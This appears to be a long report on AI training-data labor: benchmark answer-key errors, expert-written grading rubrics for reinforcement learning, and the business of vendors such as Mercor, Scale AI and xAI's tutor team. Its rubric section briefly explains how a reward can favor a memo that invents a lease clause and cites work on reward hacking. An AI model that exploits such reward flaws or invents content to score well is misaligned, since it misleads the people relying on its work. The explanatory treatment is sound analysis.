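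The rise may be even more impressive than it looks, because nobody should expect a score of 100%. In Alibaba's tests, models' scores on the faulty questions before the repairs were, on average, about 30% of their scores afterwards. If a model that knew every right answer lost marks at the same rate on 26% of the questions, it would score about 82% against the original key. This rough figure ignores the 689 uncertain questions, but it means that faults in the exam account for some of the gap between 74.2% and a perfect score.

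The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Of these, 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis now labels the original exam "Legacy". According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it gives each model one attempt at each HLE-Diamond question, without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in its October 2026 test, so the new set will probably not stay hard for long either.

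### Expert error and expert disagreement

An expert makes an error when the evidence supports a different answer and another specialist can show it. One question in the exam described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's muscles. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. Alibaba's reviewers corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates. Correcting an error like this takes a second neurologist and a few more minutes.

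Experts can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues found a question about metal fatigue whose answer depends on the assumed maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would lose the mark. Adding reviewers would not show which figure is right, because the question does not specify one. The question's author has to state the assumption or drop the question.

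Sorting one from the other can be difficult. Another question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a stronger model accepts or rejects each token. The chance of accepting a token is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

where the two probabilities are those that the stronger and the faster model give to the token. The question asked what happens if the same model plays both parts. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because the two roles run different routines on the hardware and get slightly different numbers. Alibaba's reviewers changed the answer to exactly 1 and called the original incorrect. An engineer who had run the test might well side with the original author, and one could reasonably say that the question was simply unclear about whether it meant the theory or the machine.

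Sharing evidence should reduce disagreement over facts, though it need not reduce disagreement over writing style. How much it helps depends on who the reviewers are. Among the mathematics questions that failed Alibaba's first stage, reviewers judged 60% of the answers right and 37% wrong, leaving very few undecided, but they left about two thirds of the physics questions undecided. Yeadon and colleagues, who are mostly physicists, reached a verdict on most of the physics questions they examined, though they had selected theirs differently. Some of Alibaba's uncertainty is therefore probably due to a shortage of the right specialists or of time, rather than a limit on what experts can judge.

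### What capability forced

Better models changed who could find or write a hard question. Even specialists writing for Humanity's Last Exam succeeded in writing a question that the models of 2024 could not answer in fewer than one attempt in five, and people without special knowledge would presumably have done much worse. The SuperGPQA students lost the job of choosing sources at least partly for this reason. A lab that wants questions its own model cannot answer will need increasingly specialized people to supply them.

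The organizers chose to give reviewers five minutes and contributors an incentive to defeat the models, so rising model capability does not explain why so many answers were wrong. It also did not push the students out entirely, since they still did the rewriting.

It does make checking more important. Suppose again that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key. If the models fail half of all sound questions, about 10% of the questions that get through the filter will have a wrong key. If they fail only 15% of sound questions, the figure rises to 26%, and at 5% it is 51%. Even if a lab kept hiring equally careful experts, a growing share of the questions its models failed could have wrong keys as the models improved.

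## Professionals who write grading criteria for office work

A legal memo or a bank's slide deck has no short, agreed answer that a program can check, and two good professionals would write it differently. Since 2023, AI companies have increasingly hired lawyers, doctors, bankers and writers to describe what good work looks like, and many of these professionals write rubrics.

By September 2024, Cohere had already made this change. Ivan Zhang told Reuters that a year earlier "we could get away with hiring undergraduates". Cohere also bought help from Invisible Tech, which said it had 5,000 trainers in more than 100 countries and over 1,000 contractors working for OpenAI alone. Invisible recruited by subject, so if a client wanted its model to improve at Swedish history, it looked for people with relevant degrees.

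Invisible paid up to $40 an hour, and another vendor, Outlier, up to $50. Labelbox paid from $15 for basic topics to $200 for subjects such as quantum physics. By October 2026, according to PYMNTS, recruiters were advertising $170 an hour for specialists in condensed matter physics, well below the top rate for attorneys. Pay also varies between vendors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertised to US residents on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's rate was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. Some of that gap must come from differences between jobs within such a broad category.

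### How an expert writes a rubric

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. The jobs they described fit together roughly like this:

1. An expert writes a request that a client or colleague might make. Labs sometimes want only "stumpers", requests that their current model fails.
2. The expert writes an ideal answer, which vendors call a golden output. Some projects also ask for a "reasoning trace", an account of every step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.
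3. The expert lists the criteria that define a good answer. On some projects the list comes first, and another worker writes the ideal answer from it.
4. Other workers review the list.
5. During training, the lab's model writes many attempts at the request. A second model decides whether each attempt meets each criterion, and a formula turns those decisions into a reward.

For *PRBench* (2025), a set of law and finance tasks, experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10. Each criterion had to be either true or false of an answer, and clear enough that most readers would agree which it was.

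*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the scoring model marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. An answer earns credit for doing good things and for avoiding bad ones. The formula ranks answers in the same order as a plain weighted sum, but its result always lies between 0 and 1.

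Suppose a lawyer writes a task about a tenant who wants to leave an office lease early. The lease allows this on six months' written notice if the tenant owes no rent. In three attempts, the model writes two memos and refuses to help once.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the tenant must give six months' written notice | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warns that the notice fails if the tenant owes rent | 8 | No | Yes | No |
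| Gives the last date for sending the notice | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains the position in plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relies on a clause that is not in the lease | −10 | No | Yes | No |
| Advises the tenant to stop paying rent | −4 | No | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.80** | **0.75** | **0.35** |

The weights add up to 40, ignoring signs. Memo A earns 18 points for what it includes and 14 for what it avoids, for a total of 32/40. The kind of training DeepSeek used compares attempts within a group, so the differences between scores matter, not how generous the refusal's 0.35 looks by itself.

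Memo B is the more serious problem. It scores above the average of the three, so training would make answers like it more likely, including the invented clause. If the lawyer had set that weight at −30, Memo B would score 0.50 and the refusal 0.57, and training would make answers like Memo B less likely. However good or bad the model is, a lawyer has to decide whether a mostly correct memo with an invented clause is better than no memo. *FinProBench* (2026), a set of financial tasks, handles such cases by adding criteria for catastrophic failures, which lower the score whatever else the answer gets right.

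### Models that write the criteria

Models can write rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a prompt that gives a model the question and a reference answer and asks for criteria in four groups: essential, important, optional, and pitfalls. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models each propose criteria, and a further step merges them. Ordinary programs check any criterion with a definite answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a model judges the rest.

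Labs still have reason to pay experts because their criteria seem to be better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made scoring about 27% more accurate. A lab can also use both in the same rubric. *FinProBench* starts from documents that finance professionals produced at work, and its rubrics have a median of 43 criteria. Once a rubric for a whole role exists, each new task can inherit 60–70% of its criteria, which cuts the time needed per task from about four hours to about 35 minutes. At $150 an hour, this lowers the cost of the same expert's work from $600 to less than $90 per task.

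### Inside Mercor's projects

Mercor, whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, runs many of these projects. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined hundreds of people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists. Each task took several hours, and she enjoyed the work. Mercor cancelled the project within days, then offered her a job judging a chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions in conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be practicing their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Her third project was nearly identical to the first, but she also had to make the model fail, with the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

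Some projects are much more elaborate. In what Mercor calls world-building, a group of bankers, lawyers or consultants plays the staff of an invented company, such as a mining firm deciding whether to enter the data-center business, and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team uses the documents to write requests that a model working inside that company fails to complete, along with criteria for scoring it. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offers experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check how a model builds a portfolio, profiles a client's risk and plans withdrawals in retirement.

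Other Mercor work needs no professional training. About 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025, Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", and invited the workers to a new one, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. A video editor quoted by Futurism had spent six months captioning and rating clips for the company.

Projects start and stop partly because of how labs buy data. A lab that finds its model weak in chemistry pays a vendor for chemists, then pauses the work to see whether the first batch helped. It may then ask for something slightly different, and if the new version takes longer than the vendor estimated, the vendor cuts pay or tells workers to hurry. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads (2026). Mercor's spokesperson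 told Dzieza that project-based contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change.

Time pressure probably affects the data. One retail specialist had to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model could not build. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the time-tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her requests harder, which Mercor forbids. A lab that pays for a professional's judgment may therefore receive some model-written text, as buyers on Mechanical Turk did, at a much higher price.

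### Hidden errors or new tasks

One of the two main explanations for the turn to professionals, the hidden-errors explanation, is that models improved until generalists could no longer see what was wrong with their answers. Matt Shumer, who ran the startup Otherside AI, came close to this in an interview with Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*. He said that over a couple of years "middle-school-level data" had stopped being good enough, and that companies had gone on to need high-school, college and finally expert data. OpenAI stated the same idea more carefully when it concluded from its tests of code reviewers that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate model output without help.

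The new-tasks explanation is that labs chose valuable kinds of work that have no automatic checker, and would have needed experts whatever the model's level. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that "anything high stakes" requires expert labeling, and gave legal advice as an example, in contrast to a chat with a virtual friend. According to Dzieza, by around the start of 2025 people in the industry worried that training on human ratings produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Coding was the exception, because a program could test the results. Few other fields had such tests, so AI companies paid professionals to create them.

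This is compatible with Dzieza's claim that gigs last only until machines can mimic them, because that claim is about why each job ends, not why labs hire professionals.

Mercor supports the new-tasks explanation and profits from it, because it sells professionals' time. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one task that AI tests cover reasonably well. In healthcare, 12 of 89 do. Mercor has an interest in pointing out how much work remains untested, though this doesn't make the count wrong.

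Zhang's remark to Reuters fits the new-tasks explanation better than the hidden-errors one, because he said that physicians were teaching the models how to behave in medical environments. He also described undergraduates being replaced by professionals within a year, which could be read as support for hidden errors.

The two explanations differ most clearly on which part of the work needs an expert. A weak model's legal memo might ignore half the question or stop in the middle, and a generalist could mark it down for that. Judging the memo requires a lawyer only once those faults are gone. Writing the criteria requires a lawyer even when the model is weak, because a generalist doesn't know that unpaid rent can make a tenant's notice ineffective.

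### How often professionals agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on professionals as judges. OpenAI built the test to measure how well models do real office work. It recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. These professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, each of which would take an expert seven hours on average.

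On 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, both unlabeled, and rated the model's work better, worse or about the same. A single comparison took more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues counted ties the way OpenAI had for WebGPT, and found that two graders agreed 70.8% of the time.

Guessing would produce roughly 50% agreement if wins and losses were equally common, so the agreement is about 0.4 after correction for chance. OpenAI's hourly contractors agreed about as often when they compared summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. The professionals had a far harder job, but their experience did not make them unusually consistent. If each pair of documents has a right answer and graders make independent mistakes, a grader who agrees with others this often is right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right about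 92% of the time.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, which under the same assumptions means it was right about 74% of the time. It agreed less often on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own output.

Professionals agreed with each other most often about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's. This is consistent with better models becoming harder to judge, even for people with 14 years' experience. But the graders may have disagreed because the two documents were of similar quality, as with Llama 2's near-ties. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time, and many newer models have come out since.

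These figures also help explain why labs have experts write rubrics. At $150 an hour, three votes on one pair of documents cost at least $450. For $600, a lab can pay an expert to spend four hours writing a rubric that can be used to score every attempt a model makes in training. That saving would exist even if the professionals agreed perfectly, and it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

### What experts leave out of their criteria

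A rubric works only if experts can write down what they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Nine experts in language technology and IT scored patent-based business proposals on criteria such as technical validity, market size and competitive advantage. The researchers then asked each expert to describe how they had decided, and tried to make a small language model reproduce that person's scores.

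The experts differed widely. Without information about the individual, the model matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. The researchers then edited the model using a few of each expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. When they also included each expert's own stated criteria, predictions got worse for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points, and better for only one.

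Lin and colleagues suggest that some of what experts know is hard to put into words. They also point out that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so their answers may have been rationalizations. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have used the criteria better. The experts were describing general habits, whereas a rubric for a legal task can refer to the actual lease.

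Scores that depended on what was in the proposal were easier to predict than those that required outside knowledge or a value judgment. This suggests that rubrics will capture whether a memo gets the notice period right much better than whether its advice is wise. Adding more experts may not help with judging advice, because competent people can want different things from the same proposal.

*PRBench* reports that experts agreed 93.9% of the time on whether criteria were valid. But approving a colleague's sensible criteria is easier than writing the same ones independently, and agreement can also be high by chance. If each reviewer approved 95% of criteria regardless of content, two reviewers would agree 90.5% of the time.

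### Where models judge as well as experts

Models have caught up with experts in at least one kind of professional judgment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. They wrote eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or modeling human preferences. The model under test describes an experiment but writes no code. A separate coding agent runs the experiment and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip.

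Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human researchers, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field first. The researchers had the same coding agent and the same computing budget, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the expert's score, so a model that takes 10 hours when the expert takes 20 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for a person. The 24 people were spread over eight problems, so each comparison was with the best of about three specialists. That is a harder standard than the average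 expert, but an easier one than the best of all 24.

The leading models' efficiency on these problems has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a researcher twice as efficient as the best model would lose that lead in about three months.

The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

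It is less clear what the result means for lawyers and bankers, because each problem in the test came with a quick, reliable score, which office work usually lacks. That lack is why labs pay professionals to write rubrics. In the test, the model could try something, check whether its score rose, and try again. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts had kept their scores, so the 0.54 figure understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions.

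### Testing the explanations

Zhang did not give Reuters any results comparing Cohere's undergraduates with its models, so there is no evidence that the models had matched the workers being replaced. Later results from OpenAI's test of office work cast doubt on the idea that generalists could not see the models' errors. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to professionals most often because they had not followed instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently failed to supply documents that their responses had promised. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A careful undergraduate could have spotted most of these problems in 2025, a year after Cohere had turned to professionals. But some models also invented data or miscalculated, and a generalist would have missed more of those errors.

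The reasons companies gave at the time support both answers. Shumer mentioned the level of the data, Falcon the stakes, and Zhang medical settings. OpenAI's method for choosing occupations is more informative than these remarks. OpenAI took the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then the five mainly digital occupations in each with the highest total pay. It did not consider how well models did the work. OpenAI was designing a test and may choose its training data differently, but the method shows the company starting from the value of the work.

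OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere have all used vendors that supply professionals, so it is difficult to find a comparable lab that avoided them. The clearest sign that the new task was enough by itself to require professionals comes from a much smaller company. CareYaya, a platform for elder caregivers, told Goldman in 2024 that it needed gerontologists and dementia specialists to label data for a system to train caregivers, and that its labeling costs had risen 40% in a year. It needed that expertise because of what it was building, but to save money it was willing to use less experienced people and was bringing in healthcare students and professors.

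Professionals were also easier to recruit because many were short of other work. The job site Handshake found that job postings in August 2025 were more than 16% below the previous year's, and each attracted 26% more applications. Handshake had already started a program connecting job seekers with AI training work.

Generalists also kept working. Katya's second job, rating a chatbot's tone and how well it understood instructions, is close to what labs asked contractors to do in 2022. Mercor cut the pay of the thousands of people tagging Instagram videos, but they kept the same work. According to PYMNTS, experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, so most participants are not experts. All this would be surprising if models had improved so much that an ordinary person's judgment was no longer useful.

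The effect of rising capability shows most clearly in how some expert jobs end. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had steady work writing rubrics for about a year. Late in 2025 he found it harder to stump the models, which could track down the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to struggling to produce one. Everyone else on the project had the same trouble, and the project closed. He could presumably still have written a good rubric for a question the model already answered well, but the lab was paying for questions the model got wrong. When he looked for another project, vendors wanted medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

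## Scale AI's lost customers and xAI's dismissed generalists

The linguist's rubric project closed because models had become too hard to stump. Decisions about ownership and management can also end projects abruptly, and two such decisions disrupted the market for labelers in 2025. In June, several AI companies backed away from the vendor Scale AI after Meta bought nearly half of it. In September, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about a third of the people who trained its chatbot, Grok. Some of the companies involved said they were moving toward more expert workers, so both events are a good test of how much the need for expertise explains changes in who labels data.

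### Meta buys into its rivals' supplier

Scale had grown a lot since 2019, when its freelancers unintentionally taught an OpenAI model to copy. By 2025 it supplied training data to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, valuing it at about $29 billion. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board.

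Meta gained little formal control of Scale. According to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, Meta's shares carried no votes, and Scale said it would remain an independent business. But a lab's orders for data reveal a lot about its plans. If Google orders thousands of tasks about tax returns, anyone who sees the order can guess that its model is weak at tax and that a product for accountants may be coming. Storyboard18, citing Reuters, reported that Scale's other customers feared exposing their research priorities to a competitor. There is no public evidence that Meta saw this information, though a customer would have had trouble checking.

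Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. After the deal, it reportedly planned to cut ties and talked to Scale's rivals about taking over much of the work. Google was presumably satisfied with Scale if it planned to spend a third more, so its sudden reversal is strong evidence that Scale's new part-owner was the reason. Microsoft and xAI also reportedly wanted to pull back. These accounts relied on unnamed sources, and Google did not answer Nolan's request for comment.

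### OpenAI gives a different reason

Just after Meta invested in Scale, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Within days, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. According to Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, the spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment. The spokesperson also said that over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had decided it needed more expertise than Scale could provide.

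OpenAI had a motive to say that a competitor's purchase did not affect its plans, but Forbes had already reported that it had been winding down its work with Scale for months, so the spokesperson probably did not invent the timing. Friar's remarks also fit this account. She said that a lab needs "real expertise" as models get smarter, and she mentioned academics using the models to find new things in their fields.

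Friar's statement is one of the clearest versions of the capability explanation from a buyer, who has nothing to gain from selling experts' time. It does not settle what the experts were for. Metz writes that OpenAI had shifted to building models that imitate human reasoning and agents that carry out tasks with little help. OpenAI could have needed new kinds of workers for these new products even if Scale's existing labelers could still spot every mistake in a chatbot's answers. Neither Friar nor the spokesperson mentioned testing those labelers against a model.

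### New skills or a new employer

Google's plan to move much of the same workload to Scale's rivals suggests that it wanted similar work from another company's workers. OpenAI wanted more specialized work, and according to one of Metz's sources it increasingly relied on newer vendors such as Mercor. Scale did have some experts, since it had been recruiting contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, but OpenAI may have found them too few or in the wrong subjects.

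Contractors also move between vendors, as Ruth Fowler did, so a project that moved from Scale to a rival could easily have gone to some of the same people.

Judging by Mercor's sales, labs seem to have been buying more labeling work overall as well as changing suppliers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Mercor's annualized revenue (the current pace of sales projected over a year) rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, perhaps partly because customers left Scale. Even if Google had given Mercor the whole $200 million it had planned to spend with Scale, which nobody has reported, another $150 million of growth would have had to come from elsewhere. Mercor also kept growing long after customers rushed to leave Scale.

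Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, in July 2025 and ended its work with about 500 contractors. Jason Droege, its interim chief executive, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. Losing its largest customer probably contributed too. Some people lost work at Scale while other vendors were hiring for similar projects, as we'd expect if the cause was specific to Scale.

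Rising capability therefore explains little or none of Google's move away from Scale. It may explain part of OpenAI's, but the best evidence for that is OpenAI's own statement, made just after it learned that a rival half owned Scale.

### xAI dismisses 500 tutors in an evening

Unlike most of its competitors, xAI employed many of its own annotators, whom it called AI tutors. They were its largest team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that the team had about 1,500 people, and that xAI had added some 700 since February 2025.

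Before the cuts, xAI asked staff to take tests in particular subjects by a set deadline. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* says more than 200 workers acknowledged the message, while Entrepreneur says more than 200 completed the tests. On Friday, September 12, the company emailed its generalist tutors that it was making a "strategic pivot" and that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The team's Slack channel fell from more than 1,500 members that afternoon to just over 1,000 by the evening, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The next morning, xAI announced on X that specialist tutors were "adding huge value" and that it would immediately expand their number tenfold.

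The tests probably did not decide whether most people kept their jobs. If only a little over 200 people completed them, at least about 800 of the roughly 1,000 who kept their jobs had not. The tests also measured only the tutors, so they could not have shown that Grok had caught up with them. To show that, xAI would have had to give Grok the same labeling work and compare the results. The company published no such comparison, and no figures on the quality of the generalists' labels.

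### Was xAI saving money?

xAI probably didn't switch to specialists to save on wages. It was advertising tutor jobs at $45 to $100 an hour. If the 500 generalists worked full time at the bottom of that range, they would have cost about $45 million a year, the same as 225 full-time specialists at the top. Any larger team of specialists at that rate would have cost more than the generalists, and xAI was promising to increase its number of specialists tenfold.

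The terms of the dismissals are also odd for a cost-cutting measure. *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (Parashuraman, 2025) reports that xAI cut off the tutors' access to its systems the same day but promised to pay them until their contracts ended or November 30. On the same assumption about wages, eleven weeks' pay for 500 people comes to about $10 million. xAI chose not to get eleven more weeks of labels for that money. Perhaps it thought the labels were nearly worthless, or it may have cared more about keeping dismissed workers out of its systems, as many companies do regardless of the quality of the workers' output.

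The speed of the change counts somewhat against a gradual rise in capability as the main cause. xAI had been enlarging the team for most of the year, then cut a third of it in one evening. If tutors had slowly become less useful, the company would probably have stopped hiring them before it fired them. Most of the 700 recent hires may have been specialists, which would leave less to explain, but a tenfold expansion of the specialists would then have been very difficult.

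### xAI's tutors in 2026

xAI never said how many specialists it had when it promised ten times as many, so the promise can't be checked. By June 2026 its human data team included "hundreds of experts", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). If all of the 1,000 or so people who remained after the September cuts had been specialists, ten times as many would have been 10,000. Either many of them were not specialists or xAI fell far short of its target, and both may be true.

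xAI did recruit specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes job postings in March for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about subjects such as distressed investing and mortgage-backed securities. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI also wanted accountants, scientists and comedians, to broaden the chatbot's appeal. The search for comedians does not imply that Grok had become funnier than its old tutors, since xAI may have wanted professionals simply because Grok was not as funny as it hoped.

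xAI stopped hiring AI tutors for Grok in early June. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, says that human resources could not keep up with the number of applicants and that people at the company did not expect the pause to be permanent. In early March, xAI had gone through another round of layoffs, which this time extended beyond the people who trained Grok. It had also merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The person who led training in medicine, law and science had left, as had the person who led training in finance. Days after the pause, a SpaceX engineer took over the whole team.

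The merger with SpaceX gave xAI another source of training data. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their own contributions. Rocket engineers would thus help train Grok through their existing work, unlike the Meta engineers who had been reassigned to labeling a few months earlier.

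### Generalist work carried on elsewhere

xAI's email referred to "most" generalist positions, so even there some may have survived. Outside xAI, generalists were still working in large numbers. The Instagram project that Mercor ended and restarted at lower pay in November 2025 was more than three times the size of xAI's whole tutoring team at its peak. The new rate was 24% lower, but Meta still wanted the labels.

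If labelers could no longer judge the models' output, their labels should be useless at any price, so a pay cut looks more like an employer using its bargaining power. Alternatively, models may have become good enough at tagging videos to limit what Meta would pay, which would be a mild form of replacement.

The Instagram project also shows that Meta's investment did not tie it closely to Scale. Months after taking a 49% stake in the company, Meta was still buying large amounts of generalist labor from another vendor.

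Mercor's average pay is a poor guide to how much of its work needs experts. A worker could earn roughly $130 a day from eight hours at $16 or less than an hour at $150. Vendors do not publish how their hours divide between generalists and professionals, so it is easy to mistake the most advertised jobs for the most common ones.

### A security breach stops work at Mercor

In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which attackers reach a company through third-party software. Meta then paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting on Mercor's accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind remained among Mercor's main customers.

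Rising model capability doesn't plausibly explain this. The people working on Meta's projects were no less skilled after the breach, and Meta's models had not suddenly improved. Meta set up its own large labeling unit in the same month as the attack. No report connects the two, but a company worried about outsiders losing its data would have one more reason to have employees do the labeling.

### What a vendor gains from expertise

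The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives the clearest view of a vendor's business. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the first-half total, or nearly $560 million, came from developers of AI models.

Roughly two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子, and its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter. SiliconANGLE reports that Mercor charges customers a flat percentage. If a contractor earns $w$ an hour and the vendor keeps a share $m$ of what the customer pays, its take per hour is

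$$w \cdot \frac{m}{1-m}$$

When $m$ is one third, Mercor keeps 50 cents for every dollar it pays a contractor. The table applies this average split to three hourly rates, although the real split probably varies between projects.

| Contractor's hourly pay | Customer pays | Mercor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $16, for tagging Instagram videos | $24 | $8 |
| $150, the top rate in its listing for financial advisers | $225 | $75 |
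| $400, the rate that PYMNTS found recruiters offering attorneys | $600 | $200 |

At these rates, 200 attorneys would earn Mercor as much as 5,000 video taggers working the same hours. Attorneys may cost more to find and check, but a vendor still has a strong reason to persuade labs that they need attorneys.

Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Foody says an AI agent must know how people do a task in general and how a particular company does it, given its own systems, policies and standards. Foody adds that no model inherently has either kind of knowledge, and that an agent lacking either one fails in use.

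The second kind is more convincing, but it has little to do with capability or professional credentials. A far better model would still lack an insurer's unwritten rule about which claims go to a manager, and the person who knows that rule may be a clerk with no degree. Foody's argument is therefore a good reason to hire insiders, who are only sometimes experts.

Foody's post announcing that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion includes no measurement of how much expert data improves a model. Evidence that experts write better criteria than models do does not show that experts are worth their price, because labs could also hire generalists. To find out, a lab would have to spend the same amount on experts and on well-managed generalists, train a model on each set of data, and compare the results. Labs may well have run such tests privately. They are experienced buyers with good reason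 not to waste money, so their spending is better evidence than the vendors' arguments, though still indirect.

Foody describes a network of more than five million experts getting paid to train AI models, but only 30,000 people, about 0.6% of that number, were working in August. Mercor was then paying out $4 million a day, which would come to about 80 cents each if split across the whole network.

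### Doubts about the boom

In The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo thinks the vendors' boom may soon end because customers can easily switch. Some labs, including Anthropic, have tried many startups, and individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts, while OpenAI manages vendors through a central team. The smaller contracts run from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, so a new company can quickly reach $10 million in annualized revenue. That revenue may mean only that several researchers were willing to try the product. Within days of Meta's purchase, Google was planning to leave Scale, which supports Palazzolo's point.

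Mercor seems to take the risk seriously. It told investors that startups and large companies outside the AI industry would bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also wants Chinese model developers as customers. It bought Deeptune, which spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. Some researchers think simulated workplaces like these could replace human feedback for certain tasks. Mercor maintains that experts will remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

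According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% next year and 56% by 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar that customers spend, down from about 67. The margin could rise because Mercor sells more software, pays people less, or both.

xAI's experience is a decent reply to Palazzolo. xAI tried to recruit specialists directly, attracted plenty of them, and had to stop because it couldn't process the applications. Finding, testing and paying thousands of temporary workers is a service labs would need for generalists as much as for bankers. Some of what they pay Mercor is therefore for handling the hiring, and they would pay for that however capable their models were.
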